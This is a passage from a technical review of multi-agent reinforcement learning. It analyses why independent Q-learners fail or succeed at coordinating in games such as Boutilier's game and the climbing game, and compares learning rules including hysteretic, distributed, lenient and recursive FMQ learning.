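- In state 2, both agents choose a or b. If they match, both receive 10. If not, both receive a penalty k.
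- In state 3, there is nothing to decide, and both agents receive a safe reward.

In the original game, the penalty is −10 and the safe reward is 5. Matignon and colleagues raised the safe reward to 7 and tried penalties of 0 and −100. The calculations below use their safe reward of 7 and a reward of 10 for matching. Both branches take the same number of moves, so discounting does not affect the comparison.

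If the agents match with probability m, entering state 2 is worth 10m + k(1 − m). This is more than the safe branch is worth when m is above (7 − k)/(10 − k).

| Penalty k | Value of state 2 if both toss a coin | Matching probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 70% |
| −10 | 0 | 85% |
| −100 | −45 | 97.3% |

Agent 1 values entering state 2 at its own highest Q-value there, which averages over the actions agent 2 has taken. Agent 2's unreliability in state 2 therefore lowers agent 1's estimate for action a in state 1. Agent 2 can do nothing about this, because it has no influence in state 1.

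### Reaching the good policy and keeping it

In Matignon and colleagues' experiment, each agent explored 5% of the time. With two actions, half of the exploratory choices coincide with the preferred action, so a partner strays from it 2.5% of the time. Once the agents have learned to match, agent 1's entry for the agreed action at k = −100 averages

0.975 × 10 + 0.025 × (−100) = 7.25.

This is slightly more than 7, so the good policy is still a resting point, but agent 1 would prefer the safe branch at any exploration rate above 5.5%.

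Agent 1's entry leaves out the agent's own exploration. When both agents' exploratory moves are counted, the agents match in state 2 only 95.1% of the time and receive about 4.6 on average, so they would get a higher reward on the safe branch while they keep exploring. Once exploration stops, the risky branch gives a reward of 10.

Matignon and colleagues ran plain independent Q-learning 200 times on each version, for 10,000 rounds per run, and checked which branch the agents' preferred actions led to. In the noisy version, the safe reward was 14 or 0 with equal probability.

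| Safe reward | Success at k = 0 | Success at k = −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 7 | 100% | 6% |
| 14 or 0 | 100% | 12% |

All the other runs ended on the safe branch.

The score at k = 0 is perfect even though a coin toss in state 2 is worth only 5. When agent 1 prefers the safe branch, it still explores action a about once in 40 rounds. That gives the agents some 250 visits to state 2 in a run, enough to learn to match.

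At k = −100 the agents can learn to match their actions and then unlearn it. Suppose agent 1's entries for the risky branch are all 10, ignoring the discount, and agent 2 fails to match once. At the experiment's learning rate of 0.1, agent 1's entry for the agreed action in state 2 falls from 10 to −1. Later matches raise it again, but in the meantime it pulls down agent 1's estimate for entering state 2. After four more visits that estimate is 6.8, and agent 1 switches to the safe branch.

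Agent 1 now enters state 2 only when it explores. It needs about 16 more matched visits, which take about 640 rounds, to bring the estimate back above 7. Agent 2 strays about once in 40 visits, so the next spell on the risky branch lasts only about 40 rounds. By this rough calculation, agent 1 prefers the risky branch about 6% of the time, or a little less if agent 2 also strays during the recovery. The measured success rate was also 6%, so the low rate probably reflects the difficulty of keeping the good policy as well as finding it.

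The noisy safe reward may have helped because agent 1's estimate for the safe branch sometimes dipped below 7, so the agent returned to state 2 sooner. The difference is only 24 successful runs against 12, so part of it could be chance.

Matignon and colleagues call the safe outcome a suboptimal Nash equilibrium. That is true if agent 2 would randomise in state 2, because agent 1 could then not be sure of matching. But the policies they evaluated were deterministic, so agent 1 could gain 3 points by entering state 2 and copying agent 2's action there, whether that was a or b. The frozen pairs on the safe branch were therefore at a false equilibrium, and one new learner in agent 1's place could have found the better policy.

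### When entering is worth the risk

Avoiding state 2 can be reasonable. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, discuss the game with a safe reward of 6 and a mismatch penalty of −10. If the agents choose at random in state 2, they mismatch half the time and their expected reward is 0, so the safe branch looks better. But if they have a way to coordinate, a few early losses can be worth accepting for a long run of rewards of 10.

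For example, suppose both agents choose at random until they first match and then repeat that choice forever. Let δ be the present value of one point received next round. The value W of entering every round satisfies

W = ½ × 10/(1 − δ) + ½ × (−10 + δW).

Taking the safe branch forever is worth 6/(1 − δ). Entering is better when δ is above 0.75. With Matignon and colleagues' harsher figures, a penalty of −100 and a safe reward of 7, entering is better only when δ is above 0.97.

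This calculation works because it separates the situation where the agents have already matched from the one where they have not, although both are the same state in the game. Boutilier's 1999 method generalizes this by adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the game. It then computes values for the combined states, so that agents can decide whether a coordination problem is worth entering. An independent learner keeps one set of entries for state 2, which mixes rewards from before and after the agents agreed.

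Chalkiadakis and Boutilier also object to learning rules that steer agents to the best equilibrium regardless of how much reward they lose on the way. If the agents discount future rewards, these losses can outweigh the gain. By that standard, the learners on the safe branch may be right to avoid state 2 early in training, but they are wrong to keep avoiding it once a partner has become reliable.

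### Three grid games

Plain Q-learning did much better in three games that Greenwald and Hall used alongside soccer. In each, two players start in the bottom corners of a 3 × 3 grid and move at the same time. A player that reaches its goal earns 100 points, and the game ends. If both try to enter the same square, they stay where they are and lose a point each.

- In the first game, each player's goal is the top corner diagonally opposite its start, four moves away.
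- In the second, both players have the same goal, in the middle of the top row. A player can go through the bottom middle square or straight up its own side, where a barrier stops the first move half the time.
- The third has the same goal but no barriers. A player that goes through the middle earns 25 extra points. If both go up the sides, each earns 20 extra.

The scores below are points per completed game.

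| | First game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learners | 100 each | About 50 and 100 | 100 and 125 |
| Foe-Q | 0 each | About 67 each | 120 each |

The Q-learners coordinated in all three games. In the second and third, one player took the middle and the other a side. These outcomes are equilibria, although they favour one player.

Friend-Q assumes that the partner will do whatever is best for the learner, and it failed because its players kept colliding. Over 10,000 moves in the first game, each player lost 10,000 points, one per move. Each had learned that the bottom middle square lies on a good route if the other player stays out of it, so both kept trying to enter. A Q-learner lowers its value for a move each time the move ends in a collision, but friend-Q records the collision only under that pair of actions and still assumes that its partner will choose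 differently.

Foe-Q, or minimax-Q, assumes the other player is an adversary, and its players scored nothing in the first game. A player that expects to be blocked has little reason to cross the grid. In the second game, both players cautiously try the barriers. Each gets through on a given try half the time, and both fail a quarter of the time and try again. Each therefore reaches the goal with probability x = ½ + x/4, or two thirds, which explains the score of 67.

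In the third game, the two foe-Q players earned 240 points in total, while the two Q-learners earned 225. But the foe-Q players are not at an equilibrium, since either could raise its score from 120 to 125 by taking the middle.

The Q-learners' success is consistent with their failure in Boutilier's game. The penalty for a collision is 1 point and the reward for the goal is 100, whereas Matignon and colleagues set the penalty for a mismatch at ten times the reward for matching.

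### Correct values and tied equilibria

Friend-Q's values for the first grid game are correct. In some equilibria, each player scores 100 in four moves, and several first moves are each part of such an equilibrium. But the values do not show which equilibrium the other player intends to play.

Each player has six shortest routes to its goal. The one that runs up the middle column collides with every shortest route the other player could take. Each of the other five is part of some equilibrium, but only 10 of their 25 possible pairings avoid a collision. Two players who each choose one of these five at random would therefore collide in 60% of games.

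Boutilier's game has the same difficulty in state 2. If both agents learn exactly what each action is worth with a cooperative partner, they store 10 for a and 10 for b. If each then breaks the tie at random, they match only half the time. In a game with ten such states in a row, they would match in all ten about once in a thousand attempts. Matignon and colleagues conclude that agents that find the best individual actions also need a rule for selecting an equilibrium.

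Soccer does not have this problem, because the equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable.

### Agents from separate training runs

Two agents that train together can break a tie by chance, and what they learn afterward can depend on that choice. Because each has adapted only to the other, they may do badly with a partner from another run. Researchers test for this by pairing agents from different runs, which they call cross-play. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with price-setting firms, the firms lost most of their markup.

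In Boutilier's game with k = −100, suppose one pair has settled on a in state 2 and another on b, so that each pair earns 10 per round. If agent 1 from the first pair plays with agent 2 from the second, they earn −100. If each action is equally common across runs, randomly matched agents average −45, far below the safe reward. This failure would not show up in scores from within each run.

Coordination is harder when the agents disagree about which equilibrium is best. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues study this in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* with a repeated game called Bach or Stravinsky. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

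| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Always choosing Bach gives the largest total payoff, and always choosing Stravinsky gives equal payoffs. Alternating gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product. Each outcome is best by a different reasonable standard. Stastny and colleagues call a game a mixed-motive coordination problem if different standards select different equilibria and the players do badly when they each follow a different equilibrium. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is easier in this respect, because all the standards in their paper favour mutual cooperation.

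Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two methods designed for cooperation. Neither method uses independent learners in this report's sense, although the agents paired in cross-play came from separate runs. In the first, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), each agent takes into account how its update will change the other's next update. The agents' policies depended on the previous round's actions, which served as the state of a small Markov game. Pairs from the same run averaged 2.69 and 1.34, while pairs from different runs averaged about half as much, 1.30 and 0.70. They expected this drop, because an agent that punishes departures from its own run's pattern will also punish a partner that follows a different one.

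The second method trains a cooperative policy to maximise a chosen standard, together with a punishing policy to use if the partner departs from it. Some agents were trained to maximise total payoff and others to avoid unequal payoffs.

| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the total, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both maximise the total, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both avoid inequality, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
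| Both avoid inequality, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents with the same standard did nearly as well with partners from other runs as with partners from their own, so sharing a standard solved most of the coordination problem here. Agents with different standards received no reward.

Agents that share a payoff can settle a tie between equilibria by accepting whichever comes first. When motives are mixed, an agent that is this flexible can be exploited. Stastny and colleagues consider a rule under which each agent announces the standards it will accept, and the agents play by one chosen at random from those they have in common. If both agents accept both the largest total payoff and equality as standards, player 1 averages about 3 and player 2 about 1.5. Player 1 can then raise its payoff to 4 by accepting only the largest total, and player 2 can raise its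 payoff to 2 by accepting only equality. If both do this, they have no standard in common, so they fall back on a default policy and get about 1.0 and 0.3.

### Games whose values do not determine an equilibrium

In the examples so far, the values at least identify the actions that belong to an equilibrium. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman show in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* that in some general-sum games the values do not determine how a player should randomise. Their example is the two-state game that Kash and colleagues later used to test averaging. Only player 1 has a choice in state 1, and only player 2 has a choice in state 2. The discount factor is 0.75.

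| State and choice | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium if each player's choice depends only on the state. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 gets 9 by sending and 4 by keeping, so it sends. Player 2 then gets about 5.1 by always sending and 4 by keeping, so it sends too. Now player 1 gets 0 by sending and 4 by keeping, so it keeps. Player 2 then also prefers to keep, and the cycle repeats. As in matching pennies, the only stationary equilibrium is random, even though the players never move simultaneously. In it, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

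At this equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to whichever player is choosing. A player can tell from its Q-values alone that either action is a best response, but not that it must send exactly two thirds of the time to make the other player indifferent.

A small change to the game shows that the missing information can't be recovered from the Q-values. If both zeros in player 2's column are replaced with 0.25, the equilibrium Q-values stay the same for both players and all four choices, but player 1 now sends with probability 1/2. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has a counterpart with the same equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium strategy. The state values do differ, with state 1 worth 5.33 to player 2 in the original game and 5 in the altered one. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that a method storing both kinds of value might avoid the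 problem, but they knew of none that did.

### Cyclic equilibria

The result matters for value iteration, on which minimax-Q and correlated-Q are based. Value iteration starts from a guess at the state values and uses it to compute Q-values. It then picks an equilibrium of the resulting one-step game in each state and takes the values of those equilibria as its next guess. It finds the right values for single agents, common-payoff games and zero-sum games.

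In the keep-or-send game, starting from values of 0, the choices in successive sweeps are as follows.

| Sweep | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Send | Keep |
| 3 | Send | Send |
| 4 | Keep | Send |
| 5 | Keep | Keep |
| 6 | Keep | Keep |
| 7 | Send | Keep |

Sweep 7 repeats sweep 2, and the five-sweep pattern continues forever. More sweeps or a smaller error tolerance would not help.

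Zinkevich and colleagues propose treating the cycle as a solution. A cyclic policy is a finite list of joint policies that the players follow in order and then repeat. It is a cyclic equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating at any stage. Each sweep treats the previous sweep's values as the future, so the players must follow the policies in the reverse of the order in which the sweeps produced them.

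Starting from state 1 at the stage given by sweep 3, player 1 sends, player 2 keeps three times, and player 2 then sends the game back to state 1. At that point, sending is worth about 4.66 to player 2, because player 1 is about to send again and give it 3 points, while keeping a fourth time is worth about 4.53. Over the five steps, player 1 receives 9 points and player 2 receives 6, an average of 1.8 and 1.2 per step. Both do better than in the random stationary equilibrium, which gives them long-run averages of about 1.21 and 1.13.

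The players have to know which stage they are in, so Zinkevich and colleagues imagine a referee with a clock. An independent learner whose table has entries only for states and actions can't follow a policy that depends on the stage, because it has to act the same way every time it returns to a state.

Under friend-Q's or foe-Q's assumption, value iteration stops cycling in this game, but it settles on policies that are not equilibria. With friend-Q's assumption, both players send, although player 1 would do better to keep. With foe-Q's assumption, both keep, although player 1 would do better to send.

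Zinkevich and colleagues also tested value iteration on randomly generated games. When players took turns, it failed to reach a stationary equilibrium in a minority of games, about half of which had no deterministic stationary equilibrium. It settled into a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of the turn-taking games. When players moved simultaneously, failures became more common as the number of states grew. In games with ten states and three actions per player, one method found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time, but in 26% of the games no method they tried reached a stationary equilibrium.

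## Learning rules that help independent learners coordinate

Plain Q-learning moves a Q-value towards each new result by the same fraction of the difference, whether the result is good or bad. This is a weakness in common-payoff games, because many bad results come from a partner's exploration and are poor evidence of what the action would earn if the partner coordinated. Several learning rules therefore give bad results less weight. The first four described here need no more information than plain Q-learning, so agents using them are still independent learners.

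### One bad round in the climbing game

Suppose two agents in the climbing game have settled on (a, a), and agent 1's entry for a is 11. Agent 2 then explores b once, and both receive −30. The table shows how agent 1's entry for a changes under three learning rules, using Matignon and colleagues' learning rates for hysteretic learning. The last column shows how many times in a row agent 2 would have to explore b before agent 1's entry for a fell below 0, which is what c earns when agent 2 plays a.

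| Rule | After the −30 | After the next (a, a) | Bad rounds in a row before the entry is below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, rate 0.1 | 6.90 | 7.31 | 3 |
| Hysteretic, 0.1 up and 0.01 down | 10.59 | 10.63 | 32 |
| Distributed | 11 | 11 | Never |

### Distributed Q-learning

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed the most extreme rule, under which an agent never lowers a Q-value. After taking a_i in state s, receiving r and arriving in s′, the agent computes q = r + γ max_a′ Q_i(s′, a′) and replaces Q_i(s, a_i) with q only if q is higher. Every entry starts at the lowest reward in the game, so any real result can raise it.

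Each entry is then the best result that has followed the action. In the climbing game, agent 1's entries end at 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c. Agent 2's end at 11, 7 and 6, so both agents prefer a.

This leaves the Pareto-selection problem, because in the penalty game the entries for a and c both end at 10. The second part of the rule solves it by having an agent keep its current action until another action's entry is strictly higher, and only then pick at random among the highest. The first time the agents play (a, a), both receive 10, so both switch to a in the same round. When they later find that (c, c) also gives 10, neither switches, because the entry for c is no higher than the entry for a.

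The rule never lowers a table entry, so a partner's exploration can't lower an agent's estimates, and the agents can keep exploring at a constant rate. Matignon and colleagues report that Lauer and Riedmiller proved the rule finds an optimal joint policy in every deterministic common-payoff Markov game.

The agents still have to find the best joint action once by chance. If two agents in the climbing game have settled on other actions and each explores 10% of the time, they both try action a about once in 900 rounds. Five agents exploring at the same rate, each needing to pick one particular action out of three, would all pick the right one about once in 24 million rounds.

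Distributed Q-learning fails when rewards are noisy. In the partly noisy climbing game, where (b, b) pays 14 or 0, each agent's value for b rises to 14 the first time (b, b) pays 14 and never falls, so the agents choose b. Distributed Q-learning solved the ordinary climbing game in 100% of runs and the partly noisy one in 7%.

### Hysteretic Q-learning

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced hysteretic Q-learning in 2007 as a compromise between ordinary and distributed Q-learning. It uses the ordinary update with two learning rates, α when the new estimate is above the current Q-value and a smaller β when it is below. If β equals α, the rule is ordinary Q-learning. If β is 0, Q-values never decrease, as in distributed Q-learning.

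For small learning rates, one can work out where an entry comes to rest. In a one-state game it stops where the upward and downward pushes balance:

α × E[max(r − Q, 0)] = β × E[max(Q − r, 0)].

Suppose β is a tenth of α and the partner plays at random. For action a in the climbing game, the rewards 11, −30 and 0 are equally likely, so the condition is 11 − Q = 0.1 × (Q + 30 + Q), which gives Q = 6.67. The same calculation gives the other entries.

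| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, plain average | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| Agent 1, hysteretic | 6.67 | 4.76 | 4.17 |
| Agent 2, plain average | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| Agent 2, hysteretic | 6.67 | 3.33 | 5.42 |

Both agents now prefer a, even against a random partner. The same calculation shows that this happens whenever β is less than a seventh of α. Matignon and colleagues set β to a tenth of α, and their hysteretic learners solved the climbing game in every run.

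Noisy rewards call for a higher ratio of β to α. When the agents play (b, b) in the partly noisy game, the entry for b settles at 14/(1 + β/α), which is below the 11 from (a, a) only if β/α is above 3/11. Finding a against a random partner requires a ratio below 1/7, so a hysteretic learner that can do this will also overrate b once its partner plays b.

Hysteretic learners still solved the partly noisy game in 82% of runs. When their learning rate for decreases is one tenth of their rate for increases, their value estimates against a random partner are 6.67 for a and, for the noisy b, 6.13 for agent 1 and 5.33 for agent 2. Most pairs therefore probably committed to a before they could overestimate b. A pair that drifted to (b, b) would have stayed there, because its estimates for b would have risen to about 12.7.

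### A partner's mistake or bad luck

The difficulty lies in what an independent learner can observe. Suppose action b has paid agent 1 either 14 or 0, each half the time, and another action reliably pays 11. Two quite different situations produce this record:

- The partner always plays b, and chance decides whether (b, b) pays 14 or 0.
- (b, b) always pays 14, but the partner has been exploring and has played b only half the time.

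In the first situation agent 1 should take the reliable 11. In the second it should stay with b, because it will earn 14 every round once the partner settles. A learner that averages its results gets the first case right and the second wrong, while a learner that ignores low results does the opposite. The record is the same in both cases, so no rule can get both right from it alone.

If the partner later stops exploring, the zeros disappear in the second case but continue in the first. Lenient learning and recursive FMQ both use this difference.

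### Lenient learning

Panait, Sullivan and Luke proposed lenient learners in 2006. Each state-action pair has a temperature T, which falls every time the agent tries that action in that state. When a result would lower the pair's Q-value, the agent skips the update with probability 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant. With K = 1, the agent skips 95% of such updates at T = 3, 63% at T = 1 and 10% at T = 0.1.

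Skipping nine of every ten downward updates lowers an entry, on average, as much as making all of them at a tenth of the learning rate. A lenient learner therefore behaves on average like a hysteretic learner whose β starts near 0 and rises to α. Early on it can discover that a is promising, and later it can learn that the noisy b averages only 7.

The weak point is timing, because the user has to set forgiveness and exploration schedules that depend on each other. If the agent stops forgiving while its partner is still exploring heavily, it becomes a plain Q-learner facing a nearly random partner and moves to c. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learners out of their experiments because tuning them was too difficult, but noted that earlier tests had found them about as good as FMQ.

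### Recursive FMQ

FMQ stands for "frequency maximum Q-value". Kapetanakis and Kudenko proposed it in 2002, and Matignon and colleagues later developed the recursive version. For each action the agent keeps three numbers: the ordinary average Q, the best reward so far Q_max, and an estimate F of how often the best reward comes. It ranks actions by

E(a) = (1 − F(a)) Q(a) + F(a) Q_max(a).

F jumps to 1 whenever the agent finds a new best reward. After that it moves 1% of the way towards 1 each time the best reward comes again, and 1% of the way towards 0 each time it does not.

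In the partly noisy climbing game, the first (a, a) gives both agents a new best reward of 11, and both switch to a unless another action already ranks higher. They then keep receiving 11, so F stays near 1 and E near 11. The first (b, b) that yields 14 raises E(b) to 14, but with repeated play F falls to about 0.5 and Q to about 7. E(b) is then about 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 14 = 10.5, just below 11. Recursive FMQ solved this game in every run.

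That success depends on the size of the noise. If the reward for (b, b) were 16 or −2 with equal probability, its average would still be 7, but E(b) would settle at 11.5 and the agents would prefer (b, b) to (a, a).

### Scores in one-state games

Matignon and colleagues tested these rules the same way as plain Q-learning, which had solved the climbing game in 16% of runs. They tuned the settings for each rule but did not test every rule on every noisy version.

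| Rule | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Partly noisy climbing | Fully noisy climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | 100% | 100% | 7% | – |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| WoLF-PHC | 0% | 0% | – | – |

In the fully noisy version, every joint action has two possible rewards. For (a, a) they are 12 and 10, so even agents that always play (a, a) get the best reward for action a only half the time. F was supposed to distinguish bad luck from an unreliable partner, but here a frequency of one half can result from either.

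WoLF-PHC, the rule that did well in soccer, failed in both games with penalties. Its settings let an action's probability rise by at most 0.0001 per round, or 0.3 over the 3,000 rounds, so each agent faced a fairly random partner throughout. Larger steps would probably not have helped, because the agents would have committed sooner to whichever action looked best against a random partner.

The rules also differed in the penalty game with more agents. All four succeeded in at least 91% of runs for every group size when rewards were fixed, but not when the inferior equilibrium gave a noisy reward of 12 or 6.

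| Agents | Distributed | WoLF-PHC | Hysteretic | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 0% | 87% | 98% | 99% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 14% | 92% |
| 5 | 0% | 1% | 56% | 94% |

Matignon and colleagues attribute the hysteretic learners' drop at four agents to exploration and the difficulty of tuning, but their settings suggest a more specific cause. They used β = 0.05 for two and three agents but β = 0.01 for four and five, with α = 0.1 throughout. By the balance condition, the entry for the noisy inferior equilibrium settles at 10.0 with the larger β, equal to the best equilibrium's 10. With the smaller β it settles at 11.5, so the agents rank the inferior equilibrium first. The experiment therefore changed the degree of optimism along with the number of agents.

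### Scores in games with several states

Recursive FMQ works only in matrix games, so Matignon and colleagues compared the other rules on Boutilier's game, where the learners get a reward of 10 for matching their actions on the risky branch. Plain Q-learning succeeded in 6% of runs when the mismatch penalty was −100 and the safe reward was fixed.

| Safe reward | Penalty | Distributed | Hysteretic | WoLF-PHC |
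|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always 7 | −100 | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| 14 or 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 or 0 | −100 | 0% | 39% | 14% |

Distributed learners value the noisy safe branch at 14, so they always take it. For the noisy versions, Matignon and colleagues raised the hysteretic β from 0.01 to 0.05, which lowers the resting value of the safe branch from 12.7 to 9.3, below the 10 for matching. But the larger β also gives mismatches more weight. With a partner that deviates 2.5% of the time and a penalty of −100, the entry for the agreed action rests at about 8.6, below the safe branch's 9.3. With no penalty, it rests at about 9.9, above the safe branch. The 39% success rate probably reflects chance fluctuations around resting values that are higher for the wrong branch.

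In their larger pursuit game, two predators chase a randomly moving prey on a 10 × 10 grid whose edges wrap around. To catch the prey, one predator must move onto it while the other stands next to it. A capture earns a reward of 10, and a collision or an unsupported attack brings a penalty of 50. After 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each, hysteretic learners and WoLF-PHC made about 40 captures per trial, distributed learners made about 25, and plain Q-learning made the fewest.

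Counting only captures makes the distributed learners look better than they were. In the last 1,000 trials they received 6,109 penalties, against 3,333 for the hysteretic learners and 2,325 for plain Q-learning. The distributed learners gained roughly 250 points per trial and lost about 305, while the hysteretic learners gained about 400 and lost about 167.

Optimism was less useful on a simulated surface where 270 actuators had to work together to push an object to a goal. After 300 attempts, plain Q-learning still needed about 20 steps, compared with an ideal of about three. Hysteretic learners did about as well, but the object hit the edges more often because they gave the penalties less weight.

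### Telling joint actions apart

An agent that knows which joint action produced a reward can average out noise without averaging over its partner's mistakes. Lauer and Riedmiller (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, showed how to do this without observing the partner's actions. Each agent keeps a list of values, and every agent independently selects the same position in its list. Each position then always corresponds to the same joint action, although no agent knows which actions the others take in it. Matignon and colleagues note that the method has a convergence proof but the lists grow as fast as the number of joint actions.

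Other methods let each agent observe all the agents' actions. One is optimal adaptive learning, which Wang and Sandholm presented in 2002 in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*. It was the first algorithm proved to reach an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any common-payoff Markov game.

1. It estimates the rewards and transitions, and from them a value for every joint action in every state.
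2. It builds a "virtual game" for the current state, in which the best joint actions pay 1 and all others pay 0.
3. It draws a random sample from the most recent joint actions played in that state and usually plays a best response to the sample in the virtual game.
4. If the others' actions were the same throughout the sample, and the sample contains an optimal joint action, it repeats its own part of the most recent optimal one.
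5. It sometimes explores, less often as time goes on.

In the virtual game for the climbing game, the reward is 1 at (a, a) and 0 everywhere else. Without the −30 penalty, c no longer looks safer. Step 4 breaks ties, such as the one between (a, a) and (c, c) in the penalty game.

Step 2 needs some tolerance because noisy estimates of two equally good joint actions are almost never exactly equal, and agents with different estimates could disagree about which is best. The algorithm therefore treats every joint action within a small margin of the best as optimal. The margin shrinks to zero, but more slowly than the estimation errors, so it eventually includes all the optimal joint actions and no others.

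The price is the large joint-action table that independent learners avoid. Every agent must also run the same algorithm.

### Optimistic learners with neural networks

Large games require neural networks instead of tables. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned the climbing game into a grid game in which two firefighters each pick up a piece of equipment and then put out a fire together. Two explosive devices work best, but an explosive device combined with an extinguisher is disastrous. A fire blanket is less effective but safe.

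The firefighters could see each other choose in one layout but chose in separate places in the other. Hysteretic learners with β set to 0.7 or 0.9 times α reached the best outcome many times in the first layout but only twice in the second, so seeing the partner's choice partly made up for too little optimism.

Lenient learners had trouble with both slow and fast temperature cooling. Their leniency toward a state-action pair fades only if they visit it often, and the game has at least 16 million such pairs. With slow cooling, they had not converged after 10,000 episodes. With fast cooling, they lost their leniency too early and were vulnerable to long periods of miscoordination.

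For each type of equipment, Palmer and colleagues' method estimates the range of total rewards that coordinated play produces, and it discards episodes whose total falls below that range. It mostly reached the best outcome, even with noisy rewards. However, it needs a rule that sorts episodes by the equipment chosen, which Palmer and colleagues supplied by hand. It also relies on mismatches producing a lower total reward than the worst result of coordinated play, since the agent cannot otherwise tell which episodes to discard.

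### Newer forms of optimism

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the asymmetric learning rates with a formula from the theory of risk. An agent values an uncertain reward r at

(1/κ) log E[e^(κr)].

When κ is close to 0, this is the ordinary average, and when κ is large, it approaches the best possible reward. In the climbing game, both agents prefer a against a random partner once κ is above about 0.13. At that setting, the noisy (b, b) is worth 9.8, still below the 11 from (a, a), so the formula meets both conditions, which no hysteretic ratio can do. But the problem remains in the partly noisy game, where agent 1 still ranks b above a while its partner plays at random.

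Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that, for deterministic joint policies, the resting points of their learning rule are exactly the Nash equilibria. Optimism can therefore change which equilibrium the agents reach, but they can still stop at an inferior one.

The experimental gains from risk-seeking are small. In a task where two agents tilted a table together to keep a ball centred, the best risk-seeking version scored 169.2 over ten runs, against 167.9 for hysteretic learning and 167.1 for plain Q-learning. Scores within each method varied by about two to four points, so this is weak evidence that the risk-seeking rule is better.

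Another approach uses optimism only to choose what to explore. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent a second network whose estimates only rise. The agent uses this network to choose actions when exploring and otherwise relies on its ordinary value estimates. A lucky reward can therefore waste exploration, but it doesn't permanently inflate the action's ordinary value estimate.

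In some games, agents may need only a little extra exploration to learn to coordinate. Suppose two agents choose among three actions and receive 8 if both choose the first, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. If the partner chooses the first action with probability p, the first action is worth 20p − 12 and each of the others is worth −12p, so the first is best when p is above 0.375. Uniform exploration gives p = 0.333, just below that. QMIX, a method that trains all the agents through a shared central network, estimated the value of the best joint action as −7.76 instead of 8.

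Zhang, Wang and colleagues added their exploration rule to QMIX and a simpler related method, and report higher returns and faster learning in matrix games, a pursuit game and StarCraft battles. Both methods need central training, so the agents are not independent learners during training. The climbing game is still used as a test. *QSIM* (2026), which presents a method to counter overestimated values, includes a version with rearranged rows and columns.

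### Choosing an equilibrium through small mistakes

Game theorists have long studied learning rules for selecting among equilibria in matrix games. In log-linear learning, one randomly selected agent at a time reconsiders its action while the others keep theirs. It picks each action with probability proportional to e^(payoff/τ), so it usually plays its best reply but sometimes plays a worse action.

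In a common-payoff game, the long-run probability of each joint action is also proportional to e^(payoff/τ). In the climbing game, the agents therefore spend 78% of the time at (a, a) when τ is 2 and 97% when τ is 1. This share approaches 100% as τ approaches 0.

Lower noise also makes the agents take longer to reach (a, a). To get there from (b, b), they have to make one move that loses a point and another that loses six. The waiting time grows in proportion to e^(7/τ), so halving τ from 1 to 0.5 makes it about 1,100 times longer.

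Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend such rules to Markov games with a fixed number of steps. A critic learns the value of every joint action in every state under the current policies, and an actor treats those values as a matrix game and applies a selection rule to it. They prove that, as the probability of mistakes goes to zero, the rule selects the same kind of equilibrium in the Markov game as it does in a matrix game. In a common-payoff game, log-linear learning therefore selects the best joint policy.

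When equilibria have different payoffs, which one the players reach depends on the learning rule. In the Stag Hunt from the opening section, log-linear learning favours the equilibrium where both players hunt hare. A player who deviates from the stag pair loses 1, but one who deviates from the hare pair loses 2, so mistakes upset the stag pair more easily. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* makes the general point that noisy independent learning selects the equilibrium that is safer when players are uncertain about their partner, even if another has higher payoffs.

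A different rule in the same framework avoids this. Each agent is either content or discontent, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A discontent agent acts at random. A content agent mostly repeats its action, and after any change it stays content with probability ε^(1 − r), where r is its new payoff. At ε = 0.01, it stays content 63% of the time if the new payoff is 0.9 and 10% of the time if it is 0.5. As ε shrinks, play concentrates on the joint action with the highest total payoff, provided that every group of agents can affect some agent outside it. That joint action need not be an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it is mutual cooperation.

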